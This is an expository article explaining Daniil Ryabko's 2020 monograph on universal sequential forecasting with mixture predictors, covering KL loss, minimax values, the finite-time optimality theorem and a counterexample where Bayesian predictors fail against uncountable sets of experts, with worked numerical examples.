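# Daniil Ryabko's "Universal Time-Series Forecasting with Mixture Predictors" (2020)

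## What problem does the book address?

Sequential forecasting is the task of giving probabilities for the next item in a sequence, seeing that item, and then forecasting the one after it. The items may be rainy and dry days, letters in a text or bases in a strand of DNA. The forecaster sees the earlier items but may know almost nothing about the process that generates them. Daniil Ryabko's *Universal Time-Series Forecasting with Mixture Predictors* (2020) is a short monograph on how well a forecaster can do while assuming as little as possible about that process. Mixture predictors are weighted averages of other predictors, and most of the book is about when such an average does as well as any other predictor could.

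Springer published the book in September 2020 in its SpringerBriefs in Computer Science series. It has eight chapters and 85 pages. The work is theoretical, with no experiments or data. Ryabko also posted the full text on the preprint server arXiv, as *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020), and revised it there in April 2025.

### Sources and predictors

The symbols in the sequence come from a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1. The source of the data is a measure, meaning a probability law over infinite sequences of these symbols. It determines the probability of each next symbol given the past, and this probability can depend on the past in any way. For example, the source can be a tossed coin, or a single fixed sequence, represented by a measure that gives that sequence probability 1.

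A predictor is a rule that gives probabilities for the next symbol after any past. Multiplying its forecasts along a string gives the whole string a probability:

ρ(x₁…xₙ) = ρ(x₁) · ρ(x₂ | x₁) · … · ρ(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁).

These string probabilities define a measure over infinite sequences, because the probabilities of all one-symbol extensions of a string add up to the probability of the string. Conversely, dividing the probability of a longer string by that of its beginning gives back the forecast. A source and a predictor are therefore the same kind of mathematical object, so, as Ryabko (2010) points out in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem*, one can ask two questions about a single set C of measures, the model set. Can a predictor do well whichever member of C generates the data? And can a predictor do as well as every member of C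 when the data come from a source outside C?

The classic model set is the set of all biased coins. Two centuries ago, Pierre-Simon Laplace studied this set and found that after k ones in n tosses, the probability that the next toss gives a one is (k+1)/(n+2). This rule follows from treating every bias p between 0 and 1 as equally likely in advance, weighting each p by the probability pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ that it gives to the observed tosses, and taking the weighted average of p. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of history, with a sunrise on each, so he put the odds of a sunrise the next day at 1,826,214 to one.

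Laplace immediately added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands why the sun rises. The model treats sunrises as independent tosses of one coin, which makes the calculation easy but has little to do with astronomy. In the book's first chapter, Ryabko complains that researchers often pick a model because they can analyse it. Ryabko (2018) makes the same complaint in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, and gives stock prices and human-written text as examples where the easy models look hopeless. Nobody can expect to learn the true probabilities of the prices or of the next letter in the text, even on average over the long run. Such data call for much larger model sets. One such set could allow sequences that switch between simple sources at arbitrary moments, with a limit only on how often they switch. The theory in the book goes further and lets the model set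 C be any set of measures.

### Measuring the loss

At each step the source μ has true probabilities for the next symbol, and the predictor ρ has its forecasts. Ryabko measures the gap between them by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree and becomes very large when the forecast gives almost no probability to something likely. The cumulative loss adds up this divergence over the first n steps and averages over the data that the source might produce:

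Lₙ(μ, ρ) = E [ Σₜ Σₐ μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · log ( μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / ρ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ) ].

Here E is the expectation under μ, t runs from 1 to n, and a runs over the alphabet. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits.

The formula looks unwieldy but collapses. The inner sum is the average of a log-ratio over the next symbol, drawn from the source. Averaging over the past as well leaves the plain expectation of log ( μ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / ρ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ). Adding these logarithms over t gives the logarithm of a product, and the product of the step-by-step probabilities is the probability of the whole string. Hence

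Lₙ(μ, ρ) = E [ log ( μ(x₁…xₙ) / ρ(x₁…xₙ) ) ].

Ryabko credits B. Ryabko with bringing this identity into sequence prediction in 1988. It is very useful in the theory because one no longer has to follow the forecasts step by step. Suppose that ρ dominates μ, meaning that ρ assigns every string at least a fraction c of the probability that μ assigns it. Then the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/c, and the loss is at most −log c.

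For example, multiplying together the successive predictions of Laplace's rule gives a string of length n with k ones the probability 1/((n+1)·N), where N is the number of such strings. A coin of any bias gives all N strings the same probability, which is therefore at most 1/N. This is at most n+1 times the rule's probability, so the loss is at most log(n+1). Over Laplace's 1,826,213 days, the total loss is less than 21 bits.

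This bound, divided by n, goes to zero. In much of the book, a predictor succeeds if its average loss vanishes in this way, Lₙ(μ, ρ)/n → 0. This standard is lenient because it concerns only the next symbol, allows large errors on some steps as long as they don't matter on average, and needs to hold only in expectation.

Total variation is a much stricter standard. It looks at the largest disagreement over any future event A, however distant,

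v(μ, ρ, x₁…xₙ) = sup over A of |μ(A | x₁…xₙ) − ρ(A | x₁…xₙ)|,

and requires this to go to zero with probability 1 under the source. Laplace's rule fails the test. Take a coin with bias 0.3 and the event that the long-run share of ones is exactly 0.3. The coin gives this event probability 1. Laplace's rule spreads its weight over a continuum of biases, gives the event probability 0, and goes on doing so after any finite amount of data.

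No other predictor can predict every coin in total variation either. By theorems of Blackwell and Dubins (1962) and Kalai and Lehrer (1994), ρ predicts μ in total variation exactly when every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ρ. To predict every coin, ρ would therefore have to give positive probability to the event "the long-run share of ones is p" for every p between 0 and 1. No measure can do this, because these events do not overlap and there are uncountably many of them. Ryabko concludes in the 2010 paper that total variation is probably too strong a demand for many, if not most, applications.

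For some model sets even vanishing loss is out of reach. The minimax value describes what remains possible:

V(C) = inf over ρ of sup over μ in C of limsup Lₙ(μ, ρ)/n.

A predictor's worst-case loss is its long-run average loss on the member of C where it does worst, and the value is the smallest worst-case loss that any predictor can achieve. For an alphabet of M symbols, the value lies between 0 and log M, because a predictor that always gives each symbol probability 1/M never loses more than log M bits per step.

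Regret compares two predictors on the same source. The regret of ρ against ρ′ after n steps is Lₙ(μ, ρ) − Lₙ(μ, ρ′). By the identity above, this equals the expectation of log ( ρ′(x₁…xₙ) / ρ(x₁…xₙ) ) over strings drawn from the source μ, whose probabilities cancel inside the logarithm. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) also uses the long-run version, which is the limsup of the regret divided by n.

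### Mixtures

A mixture predictor over C is a weighted sum

ν = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + …,

where each μₖ belongs to C and the weights are positive and sum to 1. The list of components may be infinite but must be countable. This is the same thing as a Bayesian predictor with a discrete prior. Bayesian predictors in general can also use a continuous prior, and Laplace's rule does so, with its uniform weight on every bias. The restriction to discrete priors costs nothing in that example: Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, cites an observation by Marcus Hutter that a mixture over the coins with rational bias has the same long-run predictive properties. Discrete priors also spare the theory some technical trouble, since a continuous prior needs a probability structure on C and an arbitrary set may not have a natural one.

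The mixture ν uses the fixed weights wₖ to average the probabilities that its components μₖ assign to whole strings. To forecast the next symbol after x₁…xₙ, it averages the components' forecasts using the posterior weights wₖμₖ(x₁…xₙ)/ν(x₁…xₙ), so weight moves towards the components that gave the data a higher probability.

Suppose three coins show 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their starting weights are equal, and the data are 1, 1, 0, 1. The probabilities of this string under the three coins are 0.0064, 0.0625 and 0.1024. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1713, gives the weights in the last row.

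| Data so far | Weight of the 0.2 coin | Weight of the 0.5 coin | Weight of the 0.8 coin | Forecast for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 1, 1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Laplace's rule gives nearly the same final forecast, 4/6.

How much does it cost to use the mixture when one of the coins would have been the right choice all along? The probability ν(x₁…xₙ) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of the terms is wₖμₖ(x₁…xₙ). So ν(x₁…xₙ) ≥ wₖμₖ(x₁…xₙ) on every string, which is dominance again. Taking logarithms and then expectations under any source μ gives

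Lₙ(μ, ν) ≤ Lₙ(μ, μₖ) − log wₖ.

This bound is inequality (2.7) in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, though the printed formula has some stray logarithms. The extra loss −log wₖ does not depend on the number of tosses n. For three equally weighted coins it is log 3, so the mixture's loss can exceed the best coin's by at most about 1.58 bits. On the string 1, 1, 0, 1, the mixture assigns probability 0.0571 and the best coin assigns 0.1024, a difference in loss of 0.84 bits.

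The argument works even if the source is not one of the components and does not resemble them. But the inequality covers only measures that have a positive weight in the mixture, and a large model set has uncountably many members, so most of them get no weight. Those members require a different argument, and finding it is much of the mathematical work in the theory.

### Why some assumption is necessary

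Lemma 2.1 in the book shows that no predictor has vanishing loss on every source. For any predictor ρ over an alphabet of M symbols, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step the symbol to which ρ gives the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/M, so ρ gives the first n symbols together a probability of at most 1/Mⁿ. The source that always produces this sequence gives them probability 1. The loss of ρ on these n symbols is therefore at least n log M, which is no better than uniform guessing.

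The bad sequence can be simple. Against Laplace's rule, with ties going to 1, the construction produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A predictor that expects alternation would get every symbol right, but it has a bad sequence of its own. If C contains every measure, V(C) is log M, so no predictor has a better guarantee than uniform guessing.

One must therefore restrict either the source or what counts as success. The book considers three versions of the problem.

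In the realizable case, the source is an unknown member of C, and the aim is to make the loss as small as possible whichever member generates the data. Depending on the set, this means either vanishing loss or an average loss near V(C). Ryabko asks whether a mixture over C can always match the best that any predictor achieves, including predictors unrelated to C.

In the middle case, the source may lie outside C, but at least one member of C predicts it with vanishing loss. The aim is a single predictor with vanishing loss on all such sources. Suppose C is the set of coins, and the source is a fair coin rigged to show 1 on tosses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. No coin in C behaves like this, but the fair-coin forecast still has vanishing average loss, because it loses one bit on each rigged toss and nothing on the others, and the rigged tosses become increasingly rare. In the 2010 paper, Ryabko explains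 the practical motive using Markov chains, sources whose next symbol depends only on the most recent ones. People seldom believe that their data come from a Markov chain, but they may well believe that some Markov chain predicts the data well.

In the non-realizable case, the source may be anything, and the members of C serve only as predictors to compete with. The aim is a long-run average regret of at most zero against each of them. If C is the set of coins and the data alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, the best coin is the fair one, which loses one bit per step, so a predictor meets the standard if its average loss does not exceed one bit. This resembles prediction with expert advice, where a forecaster competes with a given set of experts on an arbitrary sequence. There, however, the forecaster sees each loss after the round, while in Ryabko's setting the loss depends on the source's true probabilities,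 which nobody observes.

At least when the goal is vanishing loss, the middle case demands more than the realizable case, and the non-realizable case demands more still. A solution to the non-realizable case predicts asymptotically as well as every member of C on every source, so its loss vanishes wherever some member's does, as the middle case requires. A solution to the middle case has vanishing loss on every source in C, as the realizable case requires, because each measure in C predicts itself with zero loss.

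## If the source is in the model set, can a mixture match every predictor?

In the realizable case, where the source belongs to the model set C, a mixture over C can match any predictor, whatever C contains. Under total variation, the mixture succeeds whenever some predictor does. Under average loss, its loss may be slightly higher than that predictor's, but the difference disappears in the long run. The proof for total variation is short and a good place to start.

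### Total variation

The total variation distance between two measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A set C is separable in this distance if it has a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every member of C, as the rational numbers do on the real line. By Theorem 3.2 in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, a single predictor can predict every member of C in total variation if and only if C is separable. In that case, any mixture over such a countable subset, with any positive weights, also predicts every member of C in total variation.

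A measure ρ predicts μ in total variation exactly when every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ρ. Suppose μ is in C and an event A has probability ε > 0 under μ. The countable subset contains a measure μₖ within ε/2 of μ, so μₖ gives A a probability of at least ε/2. The mixture then gives A a probability of at least wₖε/2, which is positive, so it predicts μ in total variation.

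For the converse, suppose that some ρ predicts every member of C. Each member then has a density with respect to ρ, a function whose integral over an event with respect to ρ gives the probability that the member assigns to the event. Every such density can be approximated arbitrarily closely by step functions from a single countable set, so the measures with densities form a separable set. C is a subset of this set, so it is also separable.

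It follows that if some predictor predicts every source in C, a mixture over C does too (Theorem 3.1). Theorem 3.3 extends this to sources outside C. The total-variation error of any predictor converges to either 0 or 1, so each member of C either predicts the source or, with some probability, fails completely. A mixture that predicts every member of C also predicts every source that some member predicts. No member of C predicts the remaining sources, so the mixture has no successful predictor to match there.

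The set of all biased coins is not separable. Any two coins with different biases give different long-run shares of ones with probability 1, so the distance between them is 1, the largest possible. No coin can therefore approximate another, and a countable subset leaves out almost all of them.

### Average loss

Average loss is more forgiving. Take a mixture over all coins with rational bias, and let the source be a coin with irrational bias p. The mixture's loss exceeds that of any component q by at most −log w_q, so it is at most

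n · [ p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)) ] − log w_q.

The square brackets hold the loss per toss from using q when p is true. If p is 1/√2 (about 0.7071), the loss is 0.00017 bits per toss for the coin with bias 0.7 and about 0.00000004 for the coin with bias 0.707. A closer coin may have a smaller weight, but the weight adds only a fixed amount to the total loss, while the benefit of a closer coin grows with every toss. The average loss therefore goes to zero.

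The same idea works for all stationary processes, whose probabilities do not change when time is shifted. Here the mixture contains Markov chains of every finite memory length, with rational probabilities. A chain with memory length k loses whatever earlier symbols would add to the forecast. For a stationary source, this loss goes to zero as k grows, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly, so no single rate of convergence holds for all stationary sources.

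In both examples, countably many members of C come close to every source in terms of average loss. This is sufficient for prediction but not necessary. Let C consist of all fixed sequences with fewer than √n zeros among the first n symbols, for every n. As a predictor, each of these sequences suffers an infinite loss on any other as soon as the two differ, so no member is close to any other. Yet a predictor that gives a zero at step n the probability 1/(n+1) does well on all of them. Each zero costs at most log(n+1) bits and all the ones together cost at most log(n+1), so the total is below (√n + 1) log(n+1). (The book uses 1/n, which would rule out a 1 at the first step.)

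A general proof therefore can't rely on finding a member of C close to the source. Ryabko instead considers strings of each finite length, of which there are only finitely many.

### The finite-time theorem

Theorem 4.1 is the main positive result in the book. For every set C and every predictor ρ, there is a mixture ν over C such that, for every source μ in C and every n,

Lₙ(μ, ν) ≤ Lₙ(μ, ρ) + 8 log n + O(log log n).

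The mixture depends on C and ρ, but the same mixture must work for every source in C and every n. Its components come from C, although ρ may have nothing to do with C. Over a million steps, the leading term, 8 log n, is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per step. The remaining term grows extremely slowly, with small constants that depend on the alphabet size.

It follows that some mixture over C attains the minimax value V(C) (Corollary 4.1). The proof takes a sequence of predictors whose worst-case losses approach V(C), finds a mixture that matches each one, and then mixes these mixtures. The result is a countable mixture over C, and the second mixing adds only a fixed number of bits to the loss for each predictor matched.

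### How the proof works

For a fixed length n, the group of each measure μ in C consists of the strings of length n to which μ gives about 1,000 times the probability that ρ does. The aim is to cover these groups using few measures.

The construction starts with the measure whose group has the largest probability under ρ, then repeatedly adds the measure whose group covers the most new probability. The newly covered parts do not overlap and their probabilities never increase, so the l-th part has probability at most 1/l. After 100,000 choices, the uncovered part of the group for any measure in C has probability at most 1/100,000 under ρ. Since μ gives the strings in its group about 1,000 times as much probability as ρ does, the uncovered part of that group has probability at most about 1% under μ.

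The next step is to average the 100,000 chosen measures, giving each a weight of 1/100,000. Each covered string lies in the group of at least one chosen measure, and that measure gives it 1,000 times ρ's probability. The average therefore gives the string at least 1/100 of ρ's probability, so the average's loss on that string exceeds ρ's by at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits.

The number 1,000 has cancelled out. If the ratio were a million, the mixture would need 100 million measures. Each would have a thousandth of the weight but give its strings a thousand times more probability, so the extra loss would still be 6.6 bits. The measure that covers a string need not resemble the source in any other way.

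The full proof has to deal with all ratios and all lengths at once:

1. For each source μ, set aside the strings to which μ gives less than 1/n of ρ's probability. Under μ these strings have a total probability below 1/n. Sort the others into k bands by the ratio of μ's probability to ρ's.
2. Cover each band greedily, as above. If the ratio in a band is at most R, about knR measures are enough to leave a probability of at most 1/(kn) uncovered under any source in C.
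3. Give the l-th measure in each list a weight proportional to 1/(l log² l). These weights shrink just fast enough to have a finite sum. Combine the lists for all bands, all k and all n, using similar weights for k and n.
4. Add some further measures from C so that the mixture never gives a possible string too little probability. The uncovered strings have a total probability of at most 2/n and cost about n bits each for a binary alphabet, so they add only a few bits to the expected loss.

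On the covered strings, the weights and the remaining factors reduce ρ's probability by a factor of roughly n⁵k³, whose logarithm is at most about 8 log n. The ratio also varies within each band, but Ryabko takes k to be about n/log log n, so this variation adds only O(log log n) bits to the loss.

The proof shows that a good mixture exists but doesn't give an algorithm for finding it. The construction starts from a given ρ and, for every n, searches all of C for the measure that covers the most. There is no general procedure for such a search over an arbitrary uncountable set, and anyone who already had ρ could use it directly. The theorem is useful in practice because it narrows the search for a good predictor to mixtures over C. In the preprint of the finite-time result, Ryabko says that a general method for constructing the prior is perhaps the most important step still needed before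 applications.

The theorem took about a decade to reach this form. In *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, published in 2010, Ryabko proved that if some predictor has vanishing loss on every source in C, so does some mixture over C. That proof does not extend to sets with a positive minimax value, for which it gives only a loss of 2V(C). It uses only the fact that each chosen measure does about as well as ρ on its strings, not how much better it may do. In the example above, it would count the loss from the small weights but not the gain from the factor of 1,000. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, published in 2017, introduced the bands and so reached V(C) itself, but only in the limit. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, published in 2019, gave the bound for every n, which the book repeats.

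### Weights matter

For prediction in total variation, any positive weights work, because it matters only whether a probability is zero or positive. For average loss, bad weights can make a mixture predict poorly. In Ryabko's example, the k-th component produces k zeros and then only ones, while the data are all zeros. After n steps, only the components with k ≥ n still fit the data, so the mixture's cumulative loss is minus the logarithm of their total weight.

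After 100 zeros, the loss is about 7 bits with weights proportional to 1/k² and 99 bits with weights 2⁻ᵏ. After 1,000 zeros, the losses are about 11 and 999 bits. The first mixture's average loss per step tends to zero, while the second loses almost one bit per step, about as much as a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Both mixtures have the same components and differ only in their weights, which is why the proof of Theorem 4.1 uses weights that shrink slowly.

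### Is the logarithmic term necessary?

A mixture cannot always match a given predictor to within a constant. Theorem 4.2 gives a set C and a predictor ρ for which every Bayesian predictor over C sometimes does worse than ρ by an amount that grows without limit.

In the proof, C consists of the binary sequences that contain only zeros from some point on, and ρ is the fair coin, which loses exactly n bits in n steps. There are countably many such sequences, so every Bayesian predictor over C is a mixture. Suppose a mixture has 99.9% of its weight on sequences whose last 1 comes before step n. The 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings of length n with a 1 at step n then have at most 0.1% of the probability between them. At least one of them gets a probability of at most 0.001/2ⁿ⁻¹, and on a sequence in C that begins with this string, the mixture loses at least about 9 bits more than the fair coin. As n grows, the remaining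 weight goes to zero, so the worst-case excess goes to infinity.

However, it can do so as slowly as one likes if the weights are spread out enough, and the bad sequence changes with n. On any fixed sequence in C, a mixture that gives it positive weight has bounded loss, while the fair coin loses one bit at every step. But the fair coin is the minimax choice for every n, because the first n symbols of a sequence in C can be anything. Choosing the predictor with the best worst-case loss for each n can therefore produce a predictor that is useless overall.

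The gap between this slowly growing lower bound and the upper bound of 8 log n is large, and Ryabko leaves open whether the logarithmic term is necessary. The answer matters most for small model sets. For biased coins, the best predictors lose about ½ log n bits, which is 5 bits after 1,000 tosses, while 8 log n is 80 bits. The known optimal predictors for coins are Bayesian, so the upper bound is far from tight here.

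### Sets with a positive minimax value

The theorem also covers sets where the average loss cannot vanish, while most earlier work on sequence prediction deals with sets where it can. Let C consist of all fixed binary sequences in which the long-run share of ones is one third. A predictor that always gives a one probability 1/3 loses h(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits per step on each of them, where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the binary entropy. No predictor can guarantee a smaller loss on all of C, because tossing a coin with bias 1/3 produces a sequence in C with probability 1, and any predictor's average loss on such random sequences is at least h(1/3) bits per step.

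By Corollary 4.1, a mixture of countably many of these fixed sequences does equally well in the limit, even though each component makes completely confident forecasts and the mixture leaves out almost all of the sequences in C. This is possible because only about 2^(0.918n) strings of length n have close to n/3 ones. For each such string, one can choose a sequence in C that begins with it, and then give all the chosen sequences equal weight. Any sequence in C agrees with one of them for n steps, so the mixture's loss over those steps is about 0.918n bits. The full mixture combines these equal-weight mixtures for a growing list of lengths, with slowly shrinking weights.

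More realistic sets combine a predictable part with an arbitrary part. The book mentions processes in which one can predict large fluctuations but not small ones, or only what follows a price drop. Suppose each symbol records the direction of a price move (up or down) and its size (large or small). If the sizes behave like tosses of an unknown coin and the directions are arbitrary, the minimax value is one bit per step, half the maximum for four symbols.

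Another example is a coin whose bias changes abruptly. The changes can come at any time and lead to any new bias, but their long-run frequency is at most α. For this set, Ryabko gives the value

V(C) = α(1 − ½ log α).

The derivation counts ½ log m + 1 bits for learning the bias in a segment of m tosses. In the worst case, all segments have length 1/α. With α = 0.01, each segment of 100 tosses adds 4.32 bits, or 0.043 bits per toss.

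This figure appears to be too low, according to a calculation that is not in the book. If the only coins used have bias 0 or 1, the data are runs of zeros and runs of ones. If the switches between the two coins are random, with probability α at each step, their long-run frequency is α and the sequence belongs to C. Its entropy is h(α) bits per step, and no predictor can have a lower average loss on such sequences. So V(C) is at least h(α), which is 0.081 bits for α = 0.01, almost twice the printed value.

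The formula seems to omit the loss from having to locate the changes. For a mixture over all patterns of changes, this loss is at most h(α) per step, in addition to the loss from learning each new bias. The true value for α = 0.01 therefore lies between 0.081 and 0.124 bits. The error affects only this example, not the theorems.

### Prediction as a game

In chapter 5, Ryabko restates these results in the language of decision theory. An opponent, often called Nature, chooses a source from C, possibly at random. The statistician chooses a predictor and incurs its long-run average loss. A minimax strategy for the statistician is a predictor that attains V(C), and Corollary 4.1 shows that one always exists. Ryabko's result covers only one loss but needs no conditions on C. The standard theorems in decision theory allow more general losses, but they need conditions, such as a form of continuity,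 that are hard to verify here.

Theorem 4.1 also implies that mixtures form an essentially complete class. For any predictor, some mixture over C has no higher long-run average loss on every source in C, because (8 log n)/n goes to zero. A statistician who cares only about this loss can therefore consider only mixtures.

When V(C) is positive, however, there is no best mixture. Every predictor ρ then has positive average loss on some source μ in C. The predictor ½(ρ + μ) has vanishing average loss on μ, and its total loss on any other source is at most one bit more than that of ρ. It is therefore better than ρ in the long run, and it can be improved again in the same way. If V(C) is zero, a predictor that attains it has vanishing average loss on every source in C, so it cannot be improved in this way.

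Suppose Nature must reveal the probabilities with which it chooses the source. The statistician can then choose the best predictor for those probabilities, and the largest average loss that Nature can still force is the maximin value. It cannot exceed the minimax value. The two are equal for sequences with one third ones, since Nature can toss a coin with bias 1/3 and announce this. Ryabko leaves open whether they are equal for every C and whether Nature always has a worst possible distribution. If V(C) is positive, a distribution over countably many sources cannot achieve equality, because a mixture over those sources would have vanishing loss on each of them.

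## What happens if the source is outside the model set?

The guarantee for mixtures can fail in the non-realizable case, where the source may be anything and the members of C are only predictors to compete with, called experts. Theorem 4.6 in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* gives a set C for which some predictor has a long-run average regret of at most zero against every expert on every source. But for every prior over C, discrete or continuous, there is a source on which the Bayesian predictor's regret against some expert grows linearly with the number of steps. Ryabko conjectured this in the 2010 paper and proved it in *Things Bayes can't do* (2016).

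### The counterexample

The alphabet is {0, 1, 2}. For a fixed bias p, say 0.1, let S be the set of sequences of zeros and ones in which the long-run share of ones is p. (The proof also requires the share to converge at a certain rate.) C contains one expert for each sequence x in S. As long as the data agree with x, this expert gives 1 probability 0.1 and 0 probability 0.9 at each step. Once the data differ from x, it forecasts 2 with certainty forever.

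Suppose the data are a sequence x in S. The expert for x loses h(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits per step. Every other expert eventually forecasts a 2 with certainty when the next symbol is a 0 or a 1, so its loss is infinite. A coin with bias 0.1 does as well on every sequence in S as the expert for that sequence.

To compete on all other sources, Ryabko averages the coin with two more measures. One is a mixture of all sequences that are all 2s from some point on, which covers data that have departed from an expert's sequence. The other is uniform guessing over the three symbols, which keeps the loss bounded at every length. In the long run, the resulting predictor's average regret against every expert is at most zero.

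A Bayesian predictor over C does much worse. It gives the first n symbols of x the probability

φ(x₁…xₙ) = β(x₁…xₙ) · W(x₁…xₙ),

where β is the coin's probability and W is the total prior weight of the experts whose sequences begin with x₁…xₙ. (Strictly, an expert fails one step after its sequence departs from the data, which makes no difference in the long run.) The loss is therefore −log β − log W. The first term is about 0.47n bits, the price of forecasting like a coin.

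The second term is the loss from having to find the right expert. The weights W form a probability distribution over sequences, so W is also a predictor. If tosses of the coin produce x, every predictor has an expected loss of at least 0.47n bits on it. The total is then at least 0.94n bits on average over such sequences, so on at least one sequence in S the Bayesian predictor loses at least 0.94 bits per step, twice the loss of the better predictor.

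The best prior chooses x by tossing the coin, and its second loss can be calculated step by step. After each 1 in the data, nine tenths of the remaining weight belongs to experts whose sequence had a 0 at that point. These experts all forecast a 2, so the mixture loses an extra log 10 ≈ 3.3 bits when no 2 appears. After each 0, only a tenth of the weight is on a 2, and the extra loss is 0.15 bits. Since a tenth of the symbols are ones, the extra loss averages 0.47 bits per step. With p = 1/3, the total loss would be 1.84 bits per step, worse than the 1.58 bits of uniform guessing over three symbols.

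Averaging every expert with uniform guessing removes all zero probabilities, and therefore the infinite losses. The theorem still holds, though perhaps with a smaller gap.

The same set C is easy to predict for in the realizable case, where one of its experts generates the data. The expert's coin flips match x only by chance, so the data soon differ from x and consist of 2s from then on. Some mixture over C has vanishing loss on all such sources. Bayesian predictors fail on the sequences in S, but these have probability zero under every expert.

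This also shows where the proof of Theorem 4.1 breaks down. The proof could give a measure a small weight in the mixture because the measure gave its strings a high probability. A fixed sequence gives its own first n symbols probability 1, so an equally weighted mixture of about 2^(0.47n) fixed sequences gives each of them about the same probability as the coin does. But the experts in C give their own sequences no more probability than the coin does, so with the same weights, their mixture gives each sequence a probability of only about 2^(−0.94n).

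Ryabko argues that other general methods also fail here, such as the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data, and the weighting schemes used with expert advice. Each imposes some penalty for choosing among many experts, and this example allows none. The argument is plausible, but the theorem covers only Bayesian predictors. Ryabko's conclusion that one has to look "somewhere completely outside of C" is also a little too strong. On the sequences in S, a rule that always copied an expert still in agreement with the data would give exactly the coin's forecasts. It would switch experts without penalty. No Bayesian predictor can do this, and it would lead to bad forecasts with many other sets of experts.

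### When regret can vanish

The counterexample works only if C is uncountable. If C is countable, a mixture can give every expert a positive weight, so its regret against each one is bounded and its average regret goes to zero.

Some uncountable sets are also safe. Theorem 4.7 uses a distance between measures based on the string where they differ most:

d(μ₁, μ₂) = limsup of (1/n) · max over x₁…xₙ of | log ( μ₁(x₁…xₙ) / μ₂(x₁…xₙ) ) |.

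If a countable subset of C comes arbitrarily close to every member in this distance, any mixture over the subset with positive weights has vanishing regret against all of C. Unlike in the realizable case, an expert's substitute must predict nearly as well as the expert on all data, not only on data that the expert would generate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the fixed sequences with fewer than √n zeros are infinitely far apart, yet a single predictor has vanishing loss, and therefore vanishing regret, on all of them.

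Coins meet the condition. For example, replacing a bias of 1/√2 with 0.707 changes the log-probability of any string by at most about 0.0005 bits per symbol. The same holds for Markov chains of each finite memory length, which have finitely many parameters that rational numbers can approximate. By Theorem 4.9, some mixture therefore has vanishing regret against all finite-memory processes. This mixture will predict stock prices or text as well in the long run as the best Markov chain, even if no Markov chain generated them.

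For the set of all stationary processes, no predictor has vanishing regret (Theorem 4.10), even though a mixture has vanishing loss when the source is stationary. The proof uses a process that keeps restarting a fixed binary sequence t. A hidden counter starts at 0 and at each step rises by one with probability 2/3 or returns to 0 with probability 1/3. The process outputs the letter *a* when the counter is at 0 and the k-th symbol of t when it is at k. The process is stationary if the counter's starting value is instead drawn from a suitable distribution.

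Suppose the data is t itself, with no restarts. At each step, the process has probability 2/3 of not restarting, so it loses about log(3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits per step. There is such a process for every binary sequence t. A predictor with vanishing regret would therefore have to lose no more than 0.585 bits per step on every binary sequence, but every predictor loses at least one bit per step on some of them.

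Theorem 4.8 generalises this counting argument to give a condition for a single predictor to match the best expert on every individual sequence, with the long-run loss measured by a liminf. The condition uses Hausdorff dimension, a measure of the size of infinite sets under which the set of all sequences has dimension 1. For every α, the sequences on which the best expert loses at most α bits per step must form a set of dimension at most α/log M, where M is the alphabet size. This is roughly because a predictor can give a probability of 2^(−αn) or more to at most 2^(αn) strings of length n. The stationary processes violate this condition. The experts in the counterexample to Bayesian prediction satisfy it, because S contains only about 2^(0.47n) typical strings of length n. The condition guarantees that a good predictor exists, but not that it is a mixture.

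### Scoring forecasts on outcomes

In prediction with expert advice, the forecaster typically guesses a definite outcome, perhaps chosen at random, instead of stating probabilities. The standard methods give each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially with its accumulated loss, much as a Bayesian predictor updates its posterior weights. Most of this work covers finite or countable sets of experts, where the failure in Theorem 4.6 cannot occur.

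The losses in that setting are observable, unlike Ryabko's, which nobody can compute for a forecast of tomorrow's share price even once that price is known. The statistician A. P. Dawid argued in 1984 and 1992 for a "prequential" approach, which judges forecasts only by the outcomes that occur. Ryabko acknowledges the advantage of being able to evaluate a predictor directly on data.

Ryabko gives two reasons for using the true probabilities anyway. First, in game playing or market analysis, one may want to reward the expert whose probabilities are closer to the truth, even when different forecasts lead to the same action. Second, a loss defined on probabilities does not depend on how anyone uses the forecasts, for example to place bets, so there is less need to study many losses.

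The disagreement matters less for regret than for loss. The source's probabilities cancel in the regret, and anyone can compute the remaining log-ratio from the observed data and the two predictors' forecasts. In the counterexample, the sources are fixed sequences, so no averaging is needed and the losses themselves are observable. Theorem 4.6 therefore also holds for forecasters scored by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to each outcome.

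### The middle case

Mixtures again suffice in the middle case, where at least one member of C has vanishing loss on the source. By Theorem 6.1, if some predictor has vanishing loss on all such sources, so does some mixture over C.

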